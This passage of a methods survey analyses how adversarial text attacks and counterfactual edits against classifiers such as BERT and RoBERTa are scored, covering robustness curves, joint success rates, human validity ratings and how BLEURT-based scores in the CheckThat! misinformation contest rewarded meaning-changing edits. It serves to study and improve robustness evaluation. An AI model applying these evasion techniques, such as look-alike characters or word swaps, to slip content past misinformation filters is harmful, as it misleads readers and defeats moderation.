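This conclusion also affects how to read their test of whether the edited texts would fool BERT, which the attacks hadn't targeted. TYC's texts lowered BERT's accuracy most and TextFooler's least, but readers thought that a third of TYC's texts now had the opposite sentiment, so BERT's "errors" on those texts may have been correct. TYC may therefore not be the best choice for finding errors that several classifiers share, even though it lowered BERT's accuracy most.

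### Robustness as a curve

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) evaluated the classifier instead of the attack. They took 1,000 texts per dataset and generated at least 100 edited versions of each text at every degree of change. For most word edits, the degree is the share of words changed. For rewritten sentences, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. At each degree, they recorded the average share of versions that the classifier got right and the share of texts for which it got every version right. Plotting these figures gives a curve for each type of edit.

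A falling curve is evidence against the classifier only while the edits are still valid. Three annotators therefore judged 50 successful edits for each type and degree. They counted an edit as valid if it kept the original label and the meaning of the part of the text that determines that label.

| Type of edit | Valid at 0.05 | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
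| Changed word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Look-alike characters | 100% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Typos | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |

The rows for look-alike characters and typos cover edits that imitate a malicious writer, who may alter a word several times. Changing word endings at a degree of 0.3 is harmless, but typos at that degree make most texts invalid. The same fall in accuracy at 0.3 would therefore reveal a real weakness if the edits changed word endings, but would mostly reflect damaged texts if they added typos.

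Chen, Gao and colleagues then condense each curve into one number. They order the robustness scores θ₁ to θₙ from the highest degree of change to the lowest, set V₁ = θ₁ and calculate

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

They use β = 0.5. With five degrees, the smallest gets half the weight, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and the two largest a sixteenth each. A smaller β gives more weight to lightly changed texts, although they write that it emphasises heavily changed ones. With β = 0.1, the smallest degree gets 90% of the weight. A single set of weights also can't suit both synonyms and word endings. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that later work could use the human validity ratings as weights.

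### Separate columns for counterfactuals

Separate reporting is common for counterfactual text. A typical case is iFlip, the method of Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. A language model writes a counterfactual, the target classifier checks it, and the model revises it up to five times until the classifier predicts the intended class. Three columns describe the results:

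- label flip rate = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ)], the share of N texts for which classifier M gives the counterfactual x̃ᵢ a different class from the original xᵢ;
- similarity = e(x)·e(x̃) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x̃)‖), the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings;
- perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)), which is lower when a language model, here GPT-2, finds the n word pieces tᵢ easier to predict, and serves as a measure of fluency.

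The table gives the results on AG News, with LLaMA3.3-70B generating the counterfactuals and BERT as the target classifier. CGG gives the generating model the words that most influenced the classifier, FIZLE prompts it only for a minimal edit, and Causal What-Ifs has it revise its own output without feedback from the classifier. One version of iFlip gives the model a written critique, and the other adds the classifier's confidence and the most influential words.

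| Method | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGG | 0.526 | 0.694 | 122.40 |
| FIZLE | 0.416 | 0.707 | 56.59 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.636 | 0.461 | 43.56 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.900 | 0.527 | 63.86 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 0.975 | 0.460 | 66.33 |

On flip rate and similarity, iFlip with a critique dominates Causal What-Ifs, and the other four methods are all on the Pareto front. If we also count perplexity, Causal What-Ifs is on the front too, so no method can be ruled out. The results are clearer for IMDB film reviews, where iFlip with combined feedback changed every prediction and had a similarity of 0.896, better than all three rivals on both measures.

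Averaged over all their tests, Wang, Wang and Feldhus report a 78.8% higher flip rate than rival methods, with 4.95% less similarity. The loss of similarity was much larger on AG News, where the version with a critique scored about 24% lower than CGG. Three participants who rated ten AG News examples still preferred the critique version, giving it 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. These few people cared more about whether a counterfactual worked than how close it was. The researchers also plotted flip rate against similarity after each revision. Similarity fell faster after the fourth, so they suggest stopping at three or four revisions when closeness matters.

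Separate columns also show which quantity a change of method improves. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, model size correlated strongly with flip rate (0.87) but only weakly with closeness in edit distance (0.32). Asking a model to identify the key words before editing them produced closer counterfactuals but fewer flips. Mayne and colleagues found a more extreme version of this trade-off with data about people's incomes, where asking models for minimal edits reduced the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction from 97.14% to 36.30%.

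A program that has to choose between texts still has to rank them. *Macro* (2026), which trains models to write counterfactuals in several languages, ranks candidates by a score that combines flips and small edits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports flip rate and similarity side by side but warns that both only approximate quality, because neither measures whether people can use the explanations to anticipate the model's behaviour.

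### What separate averages hide

The main weakness of separate columns is that they don't show whether the same texts pass both tests. Consider two invented methods, each applied to 100 texts:

| | Method X | Method Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of the texts | prediction changed, meaning kept | prediction changed, meaning lost |
| The other 50 | prediction unchanged, meaning lost | prediction unchanged, meaning kept |
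| Evasion | 50% | 50% |
| Meaning preservation | 50% | 50% |
| Joint success rate | 50% | 0% |

The two methods would have identical averages in a table, but Y never produced a usable adversarial text. In general, if a share e of the texts changes the prediction and a share p keeps the meaning, the share that does both can be anywhere from max(0, e + p − 1) to min(e, p). With 90% evasion and 80% preservation, this joint success rate must be between 70% and 80%, so separate columns are informative when both figures are high. With 50% each, it can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so separate columns barely narrow it down.

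Published tables have this problem too. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports accuracy after the attack next to the share of words changed and the similarity, both averaged over the test set. The similarity column for iFlip also seems to include failed counterfactuals. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus checked the same counterfactuals with a different classifier, RoBERTa, the flip rates changed but the similarities stayed almost the same.

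Including failed texts in the similarity average could reverse a ranking. On AG News, FIZLE has a higher similarity than iFlip with a critique, 0.707 against 0.527, but 58% of FIZLE's texts left the prediction unchanged. Suppose the failed texts of both methods were near-copies of the originals, with a similarity of 0.95. Then FIZLE's successful counterfactuals would average about 0.37, and iFlip's about 0.48. The published columns are not enough to determine whether this happened.

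A partial remedy is to multiply the success rate by the share of successful edits that kept the meaning or label. For HydraText against BERT on film reviews, 86.12% times 77.78% is about 67%, provided the volunteers rated a random sample of the same edits. This doesn't work with an average similarity score, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every successful edit scored 0.8, or that half scored 1.0 and half 0.6.

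### Publishing results text by text

Supporters of separate reporting can reply that the fault lies in the averaging. A study can publish a row for each text, with the original and new predictions, the similarity score and any human ratings. Anyone can then calculate the joint success rate for a minimum similarity t:

J(t) = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[the prediction for text i changed and its similarity sᵢ ≥ t].

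Plotting this against t gives a curve from which the other approaches' results can be read. Its height at a chosen threshold is the success rate when that threshold is the minimum similarity allowed. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is the average product of evasion and similarity, because each successful text adds sᵢ/N to the area. A method whose curve is never below another's does at least as well at every threshold.

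The two invented attacks that tied with an average product of 0.60 have very different curves. The one that changed all 100 predictions with a similarity of 0.6 stays at 100% up to 0.6 and then falls to zero, while the one that changed 60 predictions with a similarity of 1.0 stays at 60% throughout. The areas under the curves are equal, but the curves show that the first attack is preferable up to a similarity of 0.6 and the second is preferable above it.

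Chen, Xiao and Liang published related curves, plotting success rates against limits of 3% to 12% on the share of words changed. They also compared several attacks text by text on 100 texts. The three attacks that did best individually succeeded largely on the same texts, which their success rates alone could not have shown.

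## Which part of the meaning has to stay the same

A joint success rate depends on the rule for deciding whether a text kept its meaning. Some researchers require only the class label to stay the same, while others require the whole meaning to. When the attack TextFooler edits film and business reviews, almost all of the results pass the label rule, but most of the edits fail the meaning rule. Counterfactuals usually have to keep everything the same except one chosen feature.

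### Label without meaning, meaning without label

If the correct label y depends only on the meaning m, so that y(x) = g(m(x)), then keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, because any edit with m(x′) = m(x) must also have y(x′) = y(x). This condition roughly holds for sentiment. But some labels depend on the wording itself, as in Morris and colleagues' example of "why" and "wherefore", where only the period of the English changes. An edit that keeps the meaning could also change the label in tasks such as identifying a dialect or an author.

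The label can also stay the same when the meaning changes. If an edit changes the film title in a glowing review, the review is still positive but praises a different film. Zhou and colleagues give two milder examples of Yelp reviews edited by the BAE attack. One edit replaced "shows" with "films" in "I've seen a lot of shows". Another changed "Nice atmosphere" to "Nice too", which keeps the praise but drops what was being praised.

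Whether such a detail matters depends on the task. The wrong release year for *Hannah and Her Sisters* spoiled an edit in the fact-checking task, but it wouldn't affect the sentiment of a review.

Zhou and colleagues mix the two rules. In their table of outcomes, an edit is valid if the true label is unchanged, but they test validity with a 1-to-5 score for how much of the meaning the edit preserves. Changing the film title in a review could leave the label unchanged but still score too low to pass the test.

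The label rule needs a limit on the size of the edit, because all negative reviews have the same label. Without a limit, an attacker could replace every negative review with the same misclassified negative review. The success rate would be close to 100%, although the classifier might have made only one mistake. With a limit, the rule suits tests of a classifier's accuracy, since a wrong sentiment label is an error whichever film the review is about. An attacker who wants readers to believe a particular claim has to preserve more of the meaning.

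### Three results for TextFooler

Three studies had people judge TextFooler's edits, with very different results:

| Study | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | whether the edited review was positive or negative | 85.9% got the expected label |
| Morris and colleagues | whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5 | average of 3.28 |
| Zhou and colleagues | whether the edit was close enough in meaning to count | success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8% |

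The 85.9% is a share of successful edits, while the 17.8% is a share of all texts the classifier had labelled correctly. Dividing 17.8 by 98.8 gives the share of successful edits that passed the meaning check, about 18%. The 85.9% label figure is only about three points below the 88.8% for untouched reviews.

The studies used different texts and readers, so the gap between 86% and 18% can't all be due to the question asked. The best evidence on the effect of the question comes from the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where the same participants also rated how well TextFooler kept the meaning. They gave it 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The attack, datasets and classifiers were the same, although each participant answered the two questions about different texts.

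On a scale from 0 to 1, the average meaning rating is 0.49 in the survey and 0.57 in Morris and colleagues' study. The conversion to this scale is rough because the answer options differed. Still, the ratings are similar despite the different samples, and both are far less favourable to TextFooler than the label result.

In the survey, larger edits lowered only the meaning ratings, so including many heavily edited texts probably widened the gap between the label and meaning results. Readers' English proficiency also affected only the meaning ratings, with native speakers rating meaning preservation lower than people with limited English did.

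The 17.8% also depends on the cutoff, the lowest meaning score an edit can have and still count. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to score meaning from 1 to 5 and applied it to TextFooler's edits against BERT. On IMDB reviews, the success rate was 100% with no cutoff, 57.5% with a cutoff of 2 and 19.2% with a cutoff of 3. The dataset mattered about as much, because with a cutoff of 3 the rate was 5.9% on AG News. These scores come from a model, so they can't replace readers' judgments, but they show how much the cutoff and the dataset can change the result.

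The two rules may rank attacks similarly, but they give different success rates. Across the nine attacks in the survey, the correlation between the share of expected labels and the average meaning rating is 0.87 (computed from the published figures). The main exception is the Kuleshov attack, which kept labels well but preserved meaning poorly. To measure exactly how the choice of question affects the results, researchers would have to ask the same readers both questions about the same random sample of edits.

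### Changing one feature and keeping the others

A counterfactual often has to change the true label, so neither rule fits it. Suppose that readers can check k features of a text, c₁ to cₖ, and that the edit should give the target feature cₜ the new value v. The edit has joint validity if

cₜ(x′) = v, and cⱼ(x′) = cⱼ(x) for every j ≠ t.

The joint success rate is the share of attempted texts in which the target feature changes as intended and the other features stay the same.

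*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built on this principle. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time changing what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while holding everything else constant. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or not mentioned. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the target aspect matched the goal. That figure covers only the target aspect, so the researchers also used the labels to find pairs of texts that differ in only one aspect.

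A list of features can't cover everything in a text. One worker had to add a complaint about noise to "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" and wrote "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant". The noise label changed as intended, but the review no longer mentions a hotel, and none of the four aspects covers that change.

Some features should change along with the target. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.72. A rule that held the overall rating constant would reject the best edits. Workers also often had to rewrite most of a review to change one aspect, since the distances between originals and edits, as a share of the text's length, clustered around 0.28 and 0.77.

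*LIBERTy* (2026) avoids the need for a complete list by asking readers how likely it is that the same person wrote the text in a parallel world where only the target feature was different. The average answer was 4.44 out of 5. This question allows for changes that follow naturally from the target, but a low score wouldn't show which other feature had gone wrong.

Another option is to check where the edits fall. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* calculates the share of edits that fall inside passages people have marked as justifying the label. A low share suggests that the counterfactual altered irrelevant parts of the text, which neither the flip rate nor the edit distance would show. A high share is weaker evidence, because a single marked passage can contain opinions on two aspects.

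Language models often change more than they should when they rewrite text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how a single attribute, such as sentiment, affects a reward model, which scores the quality of responses. To do this, a language model rewrites texts to reverse that attribute. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos too, so a higher score might be due to better spelling. *RATE* therefore has the text rewritten a second time, back to its original sentiment. If R is the reward, y a negative text, y₁ its positive rewrite and y₂ the second rewrite, *RATE* replaces R(y₁) − R(y) with R(y₁) − R(y₂). Both y₁ and y₂ have corrected spelling, so the effect of the typos cancels out.

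The correction works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and add a separate amount to the reward. But it corrects an average over many texts and doesn't make any single counterfactual valid.

### Flipping one opinion in a product review

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) applies the same principle to automatic editing. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a classifier predicts the sentiment towards each thing a review mentions. For example, "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" is positive about the battery and negative about the screen. Changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" flips the first opinion and keeps the second. By contrast, changing "It is easy to use and has a good display" to "It is a bad laptop and has a good display" makes the sentence more negative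 without saying the laptop is hard to use.

Rafiuddin and colleagues' method, CAVE-ABSA, finds the words that express the target opinion, rewrites them, repairs the grammar and filters the results. The filter checks the target, the other aspects, similarity, fluency, the size of the edit and contradictions such as "poor and smooth". They define validity as a flipped target with all other aspects unchanged, but report the two rates separately. The fourth column below therefore gives a range computed from those rates, from the lowest to the highest share of texts that could have met both conditions.

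| Method | Target flipped | Other aspects kept | Both | Candidates that passed the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite words from a lexicon | 76.4% | 61.8% | 38.2–61.8% | 41.8% |
| Rewriting from a prompt alone | 84.8% | 64.2% | 49.0–64.2% | 52.7% |
| Rewriting the most influential words | 85.7% | 81.3% | 67.0–81.3% | 63.4% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4% | 91.1% | 83.5–91.1% | 68.9% |
| CAVE-ABSA without the check on other aspects | 94.1% | 69.6% | 63.7–69.6% | 72.8% |

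CAVE-ABSA's lowest possible joint rate is higher than the highest possible rate of any of the three rival methods. But the first three columns of figures cover only candidates that passed the filter. Counting the rejected ones as failures lowers CAVE-ABSA's joint rate to between 58% and 63% of everything it generated. This lower range is a better guide to how often the method produces a usable text, though someone building a dataset can easily discard failures and may prefer the higher one.

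In the last row, dropping the check on other aspects raises the flip rate slightly and lowers the share of kept aspects by 21.5 points. Removing the filter can't alone explain so large a fall, so the row is weaker evidence that the check is essential than it seems. With the check, 62.8% of all candidates passed and kept their other aspects (68.9% × 91.1%). Without it, only 50.7% did. Removing a check only lets more texts through, so if both versions had started from the same candidates, the same 62.8% would still have passed, and at least 86% of the accepted texts would have kept their other aspects. The two versions probably also differed in which candidates they generated or ranked highest.

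The check is also looser than the definition, which requires every other aspect to stay the same. The program averages the classifier's probabilities that they did. If four aspects have a probability of 0.99 and a fifth has 0.10, the average is 0.81, which could pass even though one opinion has probably changed. For sentences with only one aspect, the program sets the value to 1 because there is nothing else to keep. If the published rate counts those sentences this way, it makes the method look better than it is at the harder task of keeping other aspects the same.

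All these labels come from classifiers, and the choice of classifier affected the results. When Rafiuddin and colleagues replaced the aspect-level classifier in the filter with one that judges the sentiment of the whole sentence, the share of texts that kept their other aspects fell from 91.1% to 74.8%.

### Which model confirms the flip

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish counterfactuals that explain a model, which have to flip that model's prediction, from counterfactuals used as training data, which have to flip the true label. For training data, researchers commonly have a model, rather than a person, check the new label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had five language models write counterfactuals with two methods, and compared the flip rates found by 15 checking models with the labels chosen by 90 people.

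The table shows results for one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one method, FIZLE. Each column covers 45 texts, and all the checkers in a column judged counterfactuals of the same originals.

| Checker | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 31.1% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 37.8% | 85.4% | 68.9% |
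| Qwen2.5-7B, checking its own texts | 62.2% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi4-14B, not trained on the dataset | 66.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| Readers | 80.0% | 62.2% | 100.0% |

On news topics, the flip rate more than doubles when Phi4 replaces BERT as the checker. All four models found fewer flips than readers did on news topics but more on film reviews, so no fixed correction would make their results match the readers'. Accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to choosing a checker. BERT was the most accurate model on ordinary news (an F1 score of 95.1, against 80.5 for Phi4), but it was the furthest from readers' judgments on these counterfactuals. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that the models that agreed with readers most often were from a different family than the model that wrote the counterfactuals and had not been trained on the dataset.

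Many counterfactuals are hard to label because the edit is incomplete. In one, the language model had to turn a sports report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson into a business report. It had Johnson strike out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and end a losing streak "in the stock market", but left the teams and the score in place. A reader could justify labeling the result as sport, business or neither.

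The readers' figures also have problems. With 45 texts, the margin of error on a rate of 62% is about 14 points either way. On sentence pairs, readers found a flip in all 450 texts, across five language models and both methods. This is hard to believe, since trained workers for *Adversarial GLUE* got 15% of similar pairs wrong even by majority vote. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the readers. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described the task as a study of how people simulate a model's behaviour, which isn't quite the same as judging what is true of a text.

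Counterfactuals intended as training data can be tested more directly by training a classifier on them and seeing whether it improves. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a fresh BERT model on 500 original texts, with and without counterfactuals labelled by each checker. Without the counterfactuals, its accuracy on ordinary news was 76.6%. For all five language models, the best result came from labels assigned by the trained BERT or RoBERTa, with accuracies between 86.6% and 88.1%. These checkers agreed least with readers on news topics. Their advantage may arise because the new classifier was also a BERT model. The advantage didn't extend to the counterfactuals that readers had labelled, where accuracy on news topics stayed between 24% and 31% whichever checker had supplied the training labels.

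### Choosing the rule for a given use

The right rule depends on how the text will be used. In a test of a sentiment classifier, the relevant feature is sentiment, so readers should label the sentiment of the edited texts, and the experimenter should limit the size of the edits. In a test of a misinformation filter, readers should state what the edited text claims, because changing a name or date can turn a false story into a different false story or a true one.

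When a counterfactual is meant to explain a classifier, only that classifier's output can confirm the flip. If BERT is the model being explained, its 31% is the correct flip rate, whatever readers think of the new topic. Readers still need to check that the other features stayed the same, or the explanation may identify the wrong feature as the cause. When counterfactuals are used as training data, readers should confirm the new label, with "unclear" as a possible answer. The final test is the classifier's accuracy on new texts like those it will be used on.

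When it isn't obvious which features matter, a small pilot study can help. Readers label both versions of a random sample of texts, rate how much of the meaning survived and note what changed. If the label rule and the meaning rule favour the same attack or method, the choice between them makes little practical difference. Otherwise, the people who will use the results can examine the texts that pass only one rule and decide whether they should count.

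## Whether similarity scores agree with readers

Similarity thresholds and combined scores both rely on an automatic estimate of how much meaning an edit preserved. The organisers of InCrediblAE, a 2024 contest, ranked six teams' attacks by BODEGA score, which multiplies evasion by similarity in meaning and in characters (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). They then had people judge a sample of the edited texts, and the ranking based on those judgements was almost the opposite of the ranking by BODEGA score.

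### Six teams, fifteen settings

The teams attacked classifiers for five tasks. Four came from the original BODEGA benchmark: propaganda, fact checking, rumours and partisan news. The fifth was to decide whether a tweet supported a known false claim about COVID-19. The three target classifiers for each task were a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network), BERT, and a version of RoBERTa that the organisers had trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The leaderboard averaged the BODEGA scores over all 15 combinations of task and classifier.

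OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri replaced whole words, mostly with suggestions from a language model. SINAI replaced letters with look-alike characters, and TurQUaz also put spaces inside words. MMU_NLP combined character changes with word replacements.

The human ratings cover only one of the 15 settings, fact checking with RoBERTa as the target. The organisers chose fact checking because even a small edit there can change the meaning, so automatic scores were likely to work poorly. For each team, they randomly selected 100 edited texts that had changed the model's prediction. One contest participant and one organiser compared each edited text with the original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the edit preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third rater settled disagreements.

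| Team | Type of edit | BODEGA score, all settings | BODEGA score, rated setting | BLEURT, rated setting | Meaning kept, according to readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFact | words | 0.7458 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.7074 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | characters | 0.4859 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 0.4776 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 0.3848 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 96% |
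| SINAI | characters | 0.3507 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 99% |

OpenFact won the contest although only 11% of its rated texts kept their meaning, while SINAI came last with 99%. The two teams that readers rated highest scored below BERT-ATTACK, an older attack that averaged 0.4261 when the organisers ran it for comparison.

It would be unfair to compare an average over 15 settings with ratings from one, so the fourth column gives the BODEGA scores for the rated setting alone. The disagreement there is slightly worse. Spearman's rank correlation is

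ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here Σd² is 68, which gives a ρ of −0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six teams would disagree this much or more.

This doesn't mean that a high BODEGA score generally indicates lost meaning. When BERT was the target in the fact-checking task, SINAI changed 97% of the predictions and had the best BODEGA score, 0.82. If readers had judged the teams' edits against BERT as they judged those against RoBERTa, the correlation between their ranking and BODEGA's would have been about −0.03. With RoBERTa as the target, the correlation between the readers' ranking and BLEURT alone is also close to zero, at 0.09, so BLEURT barely indicated which teams had kept the meaning. BODEGA reversed the readers' ranking there because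 the two teams whose edits best preserved meaning changed fewer of RoBERTa's predictions, and BLEURT did not lower the other teams' scores enough to offset that difference.

### Joint success in the rated setting

A combined score is meant to reward evasion as well as preserved meaning, so the joint success rate is a better standard for it than a ranking by meaning alone. The joint success rate is the evasion rate times the share of evading texts that kept their meaning.

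The organisers published each team's evasion rate. The human ratings estimate how often successful attacks preserve meaning, because the raters saw only successful attacks. If the sample had included failed attacks, multiplying the two rates would give the correct share of attacks that both evade and preserve meaning only if the two were independent, which is unlikely.

| Team | Changed predictions | Meaning kept among those | Estimated joint success |
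| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures; the organisers did not report it. Its rank correlation with the BODEGA scores is −0.71. The two attacks with the highest BODEGA scores in this setting had the lowest estimated joint success.

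With 100 rated texts, the margin of error for TurQUaz is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so its rate can't be distinguished from MMU_NLP's. The order of the three word-replacing teams is also uncertain. But the gap between SINAI's 50% and Palöri's 14% is far too large to be sampling error. The contest essentially compared character changes, which readers usually accepted, with word replacements, which they usually rejected.

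The calculation also assumes that all the rated texts targeted RoBERTa. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, by members of TextTrojaners, reports that 96% of the team's rated texts did. This doesn't affect the team's joint rate, because its attack changed nearly all the fact-checking predictions of all three classifiers.

### How reliable the ratings are

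The first two raters agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of pairs on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. In the ratings the CheckThat! Lab released, 47% of the final labels are "preserve", 36% "change" and 17% "no sense". If each rater used the labels in about these proportions, pₑ is roughly 0.38, and the raters agreed on about 70% of the pairs.

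That agreement is only moderate, but it is enough to distinguish 11% from 96%. The released labels total 680, although the published account describes 600 pairs. The 80 extra labels are unexplained, but they are too few to account for the gap between the two types of edit.

The ratings behind SINAI's 99% show that people could still read texts containing look-alike letters. The organisers infer from this result that such letters can deceive the annotator's eye, but the ratings don't support that, since the raters saw the changes highlighted and answered a question about meaning. The organisers acknowledge that their evaluation didn't measure how suspicious the texts looked, so it doesn't show whether someone scrolling through a news feed would notice the letters.

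### How a changed fact gets a high score

Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, examined their own edits to find out why readers had rejected so many. They estimate that about half of the edits they examined added false information. One changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, such as one that changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Another 10% failed for other reasons, including stray French words, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

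In the *Grease* example, the edit turned a false claim into a true one. If the evidence mentions the soundtrack, a classifier that now accepts the claim is right. BODEGA still counts the changed prediction as a success and gives the edit a high character score because most of the sentence is the same.

Lewoniewski and colleagues give two reasons for BLEURT's high scores. It may be less sensitive than people to such changes, and BODEGA averages it over sentences. As an invented example, suppose a false claim comes with two sentences of evidence. If the edited claim scores 0.4 and each unchanged evidence sentence scores 1.0, the average is 0.8, close to the 0.82 that OpenFact's edits received. The claim counts for only a third of this average, but the correct answer depends entirely on whether the claim matches the evidence.

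Lewoniewski and colleagues argue that a text keeps most of its meaning when an edit alters one sentence out of an average of six. This argument is reasonable for a long news article but not for fact checking, where the altered sentence may be the claim being checked.

Conversely, similarity scores can be too low for changes to single characters. Readers accepted 96% of MMU_NLP's edits, but the edits' average BLEURT score was 0.78, below OpenFact's 0.82. Readers still recognize a misspelled word, while replacing it with a different word can change the facts even if the sentence stays fluent.

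### Searching finds the score's mistakes

A similarity score can agree well with readers' judgments on ordinary sentence pairs and still fail when an attack uses it. The attack keeps only edits that change the classifier's prediction, and an accurate classifier changes its prediction mostly when the meaning has changed.

Suppose an attack tries 1,000 edits, of which 500 keep the meaning and 500 reverse it. The classifier wrongly changes its prediction for 2% of the edits that keep the meaning and correctly changes it for 90% of the reversals. That leaves 10 real adversarial examples and 450 reversed texts. A similarity model that is right 90% of the time in both groups would accept 9 of the 10 real examples but still accept 45 of the 450 reversed texts. Five out of six reported successes would then be reversed texts.

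If the classifier wrongly changed its prediction for 20% of the edits that keep the meaning, 90 real examples would pass the similarity filter along with the same 45 reversals, so two thirds of the successes would be real. The same filter is therefore less trustworthy when the classifier is more robust.

Choosing the edit with the highest similarity score makes the problem worse. TextTrojaners' attack collected edits that changed the prediction, usually ten or more, and returned the one with the highest BLEURT score. In a simple model, each score is the true similarity plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If r is the correlation between the score and the true similarity, then on average only r² of the chosen edit's lead over the mean score comes from higher true similarity. With an r of 0.6, about the correlation that Michel and colleagues measured between chrF and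 human ratings of French sentences, 64% of the lead is error. In the rated setting, TextTrojaners had the highest average BLEURT score of the word-replacing teams and the fewest edits that kept the meaning.

The replacement words also came from a language model and were sometimes absurd. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Among 6,503 successful edits, the attack inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. TextTrojaners' 2025 paper reports the 7% result and discusses these failures, but its abstract still describes the attack as preserving semantic similarity.

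Studies of machine translation have found similar problems. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) examines a model trained to produce translations with high BLEURT scores. When its score peaked, the model produced many similar German sentences regardless of the English source. This is an extreme case, because training a model to raise a score exploits the score's errors much more thoroughly than choosing among ten edits does.

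Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used a milder form of selection. They generated many candidate translations and chose those that COMET, another neural score, rated best against the other candidates. The chosen translations showed that COMET wasn't sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, which OpenFact's rejected edits had also often changed. Additional training on artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness.

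### Second-order adversarial examples

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, uses "second-order adversarial example" for an edited text that changes the original meaning but is still accepted by the similarity model, whether or not it fools the target classifier. A first-order adversarial example preserves the meaning and fools the classifier.

In one example, the classifier has to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An edit changes the first sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gives the original and edited sentences a cosine similarity of 0.93, so an attack that requires at least 0.9 would count the classifier's correct switch as an error.

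Morris measured how easily a similarity model can be fooled by running two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds. One replaced words with synonyms until the classifier changed its prediction. The other replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. Plotting the first attack's success rate against the second's gives a curve. The area under this curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is higher if many synonym edits pass before many antonym edits do as the threshold is lowered.

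USE did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, although in one it led by only 0.383 to 0.382. Neither was close to perfect, with scores ranging from 0.383 to 0.730 for USE and from 0.290 to 0.590 for BERTScore.

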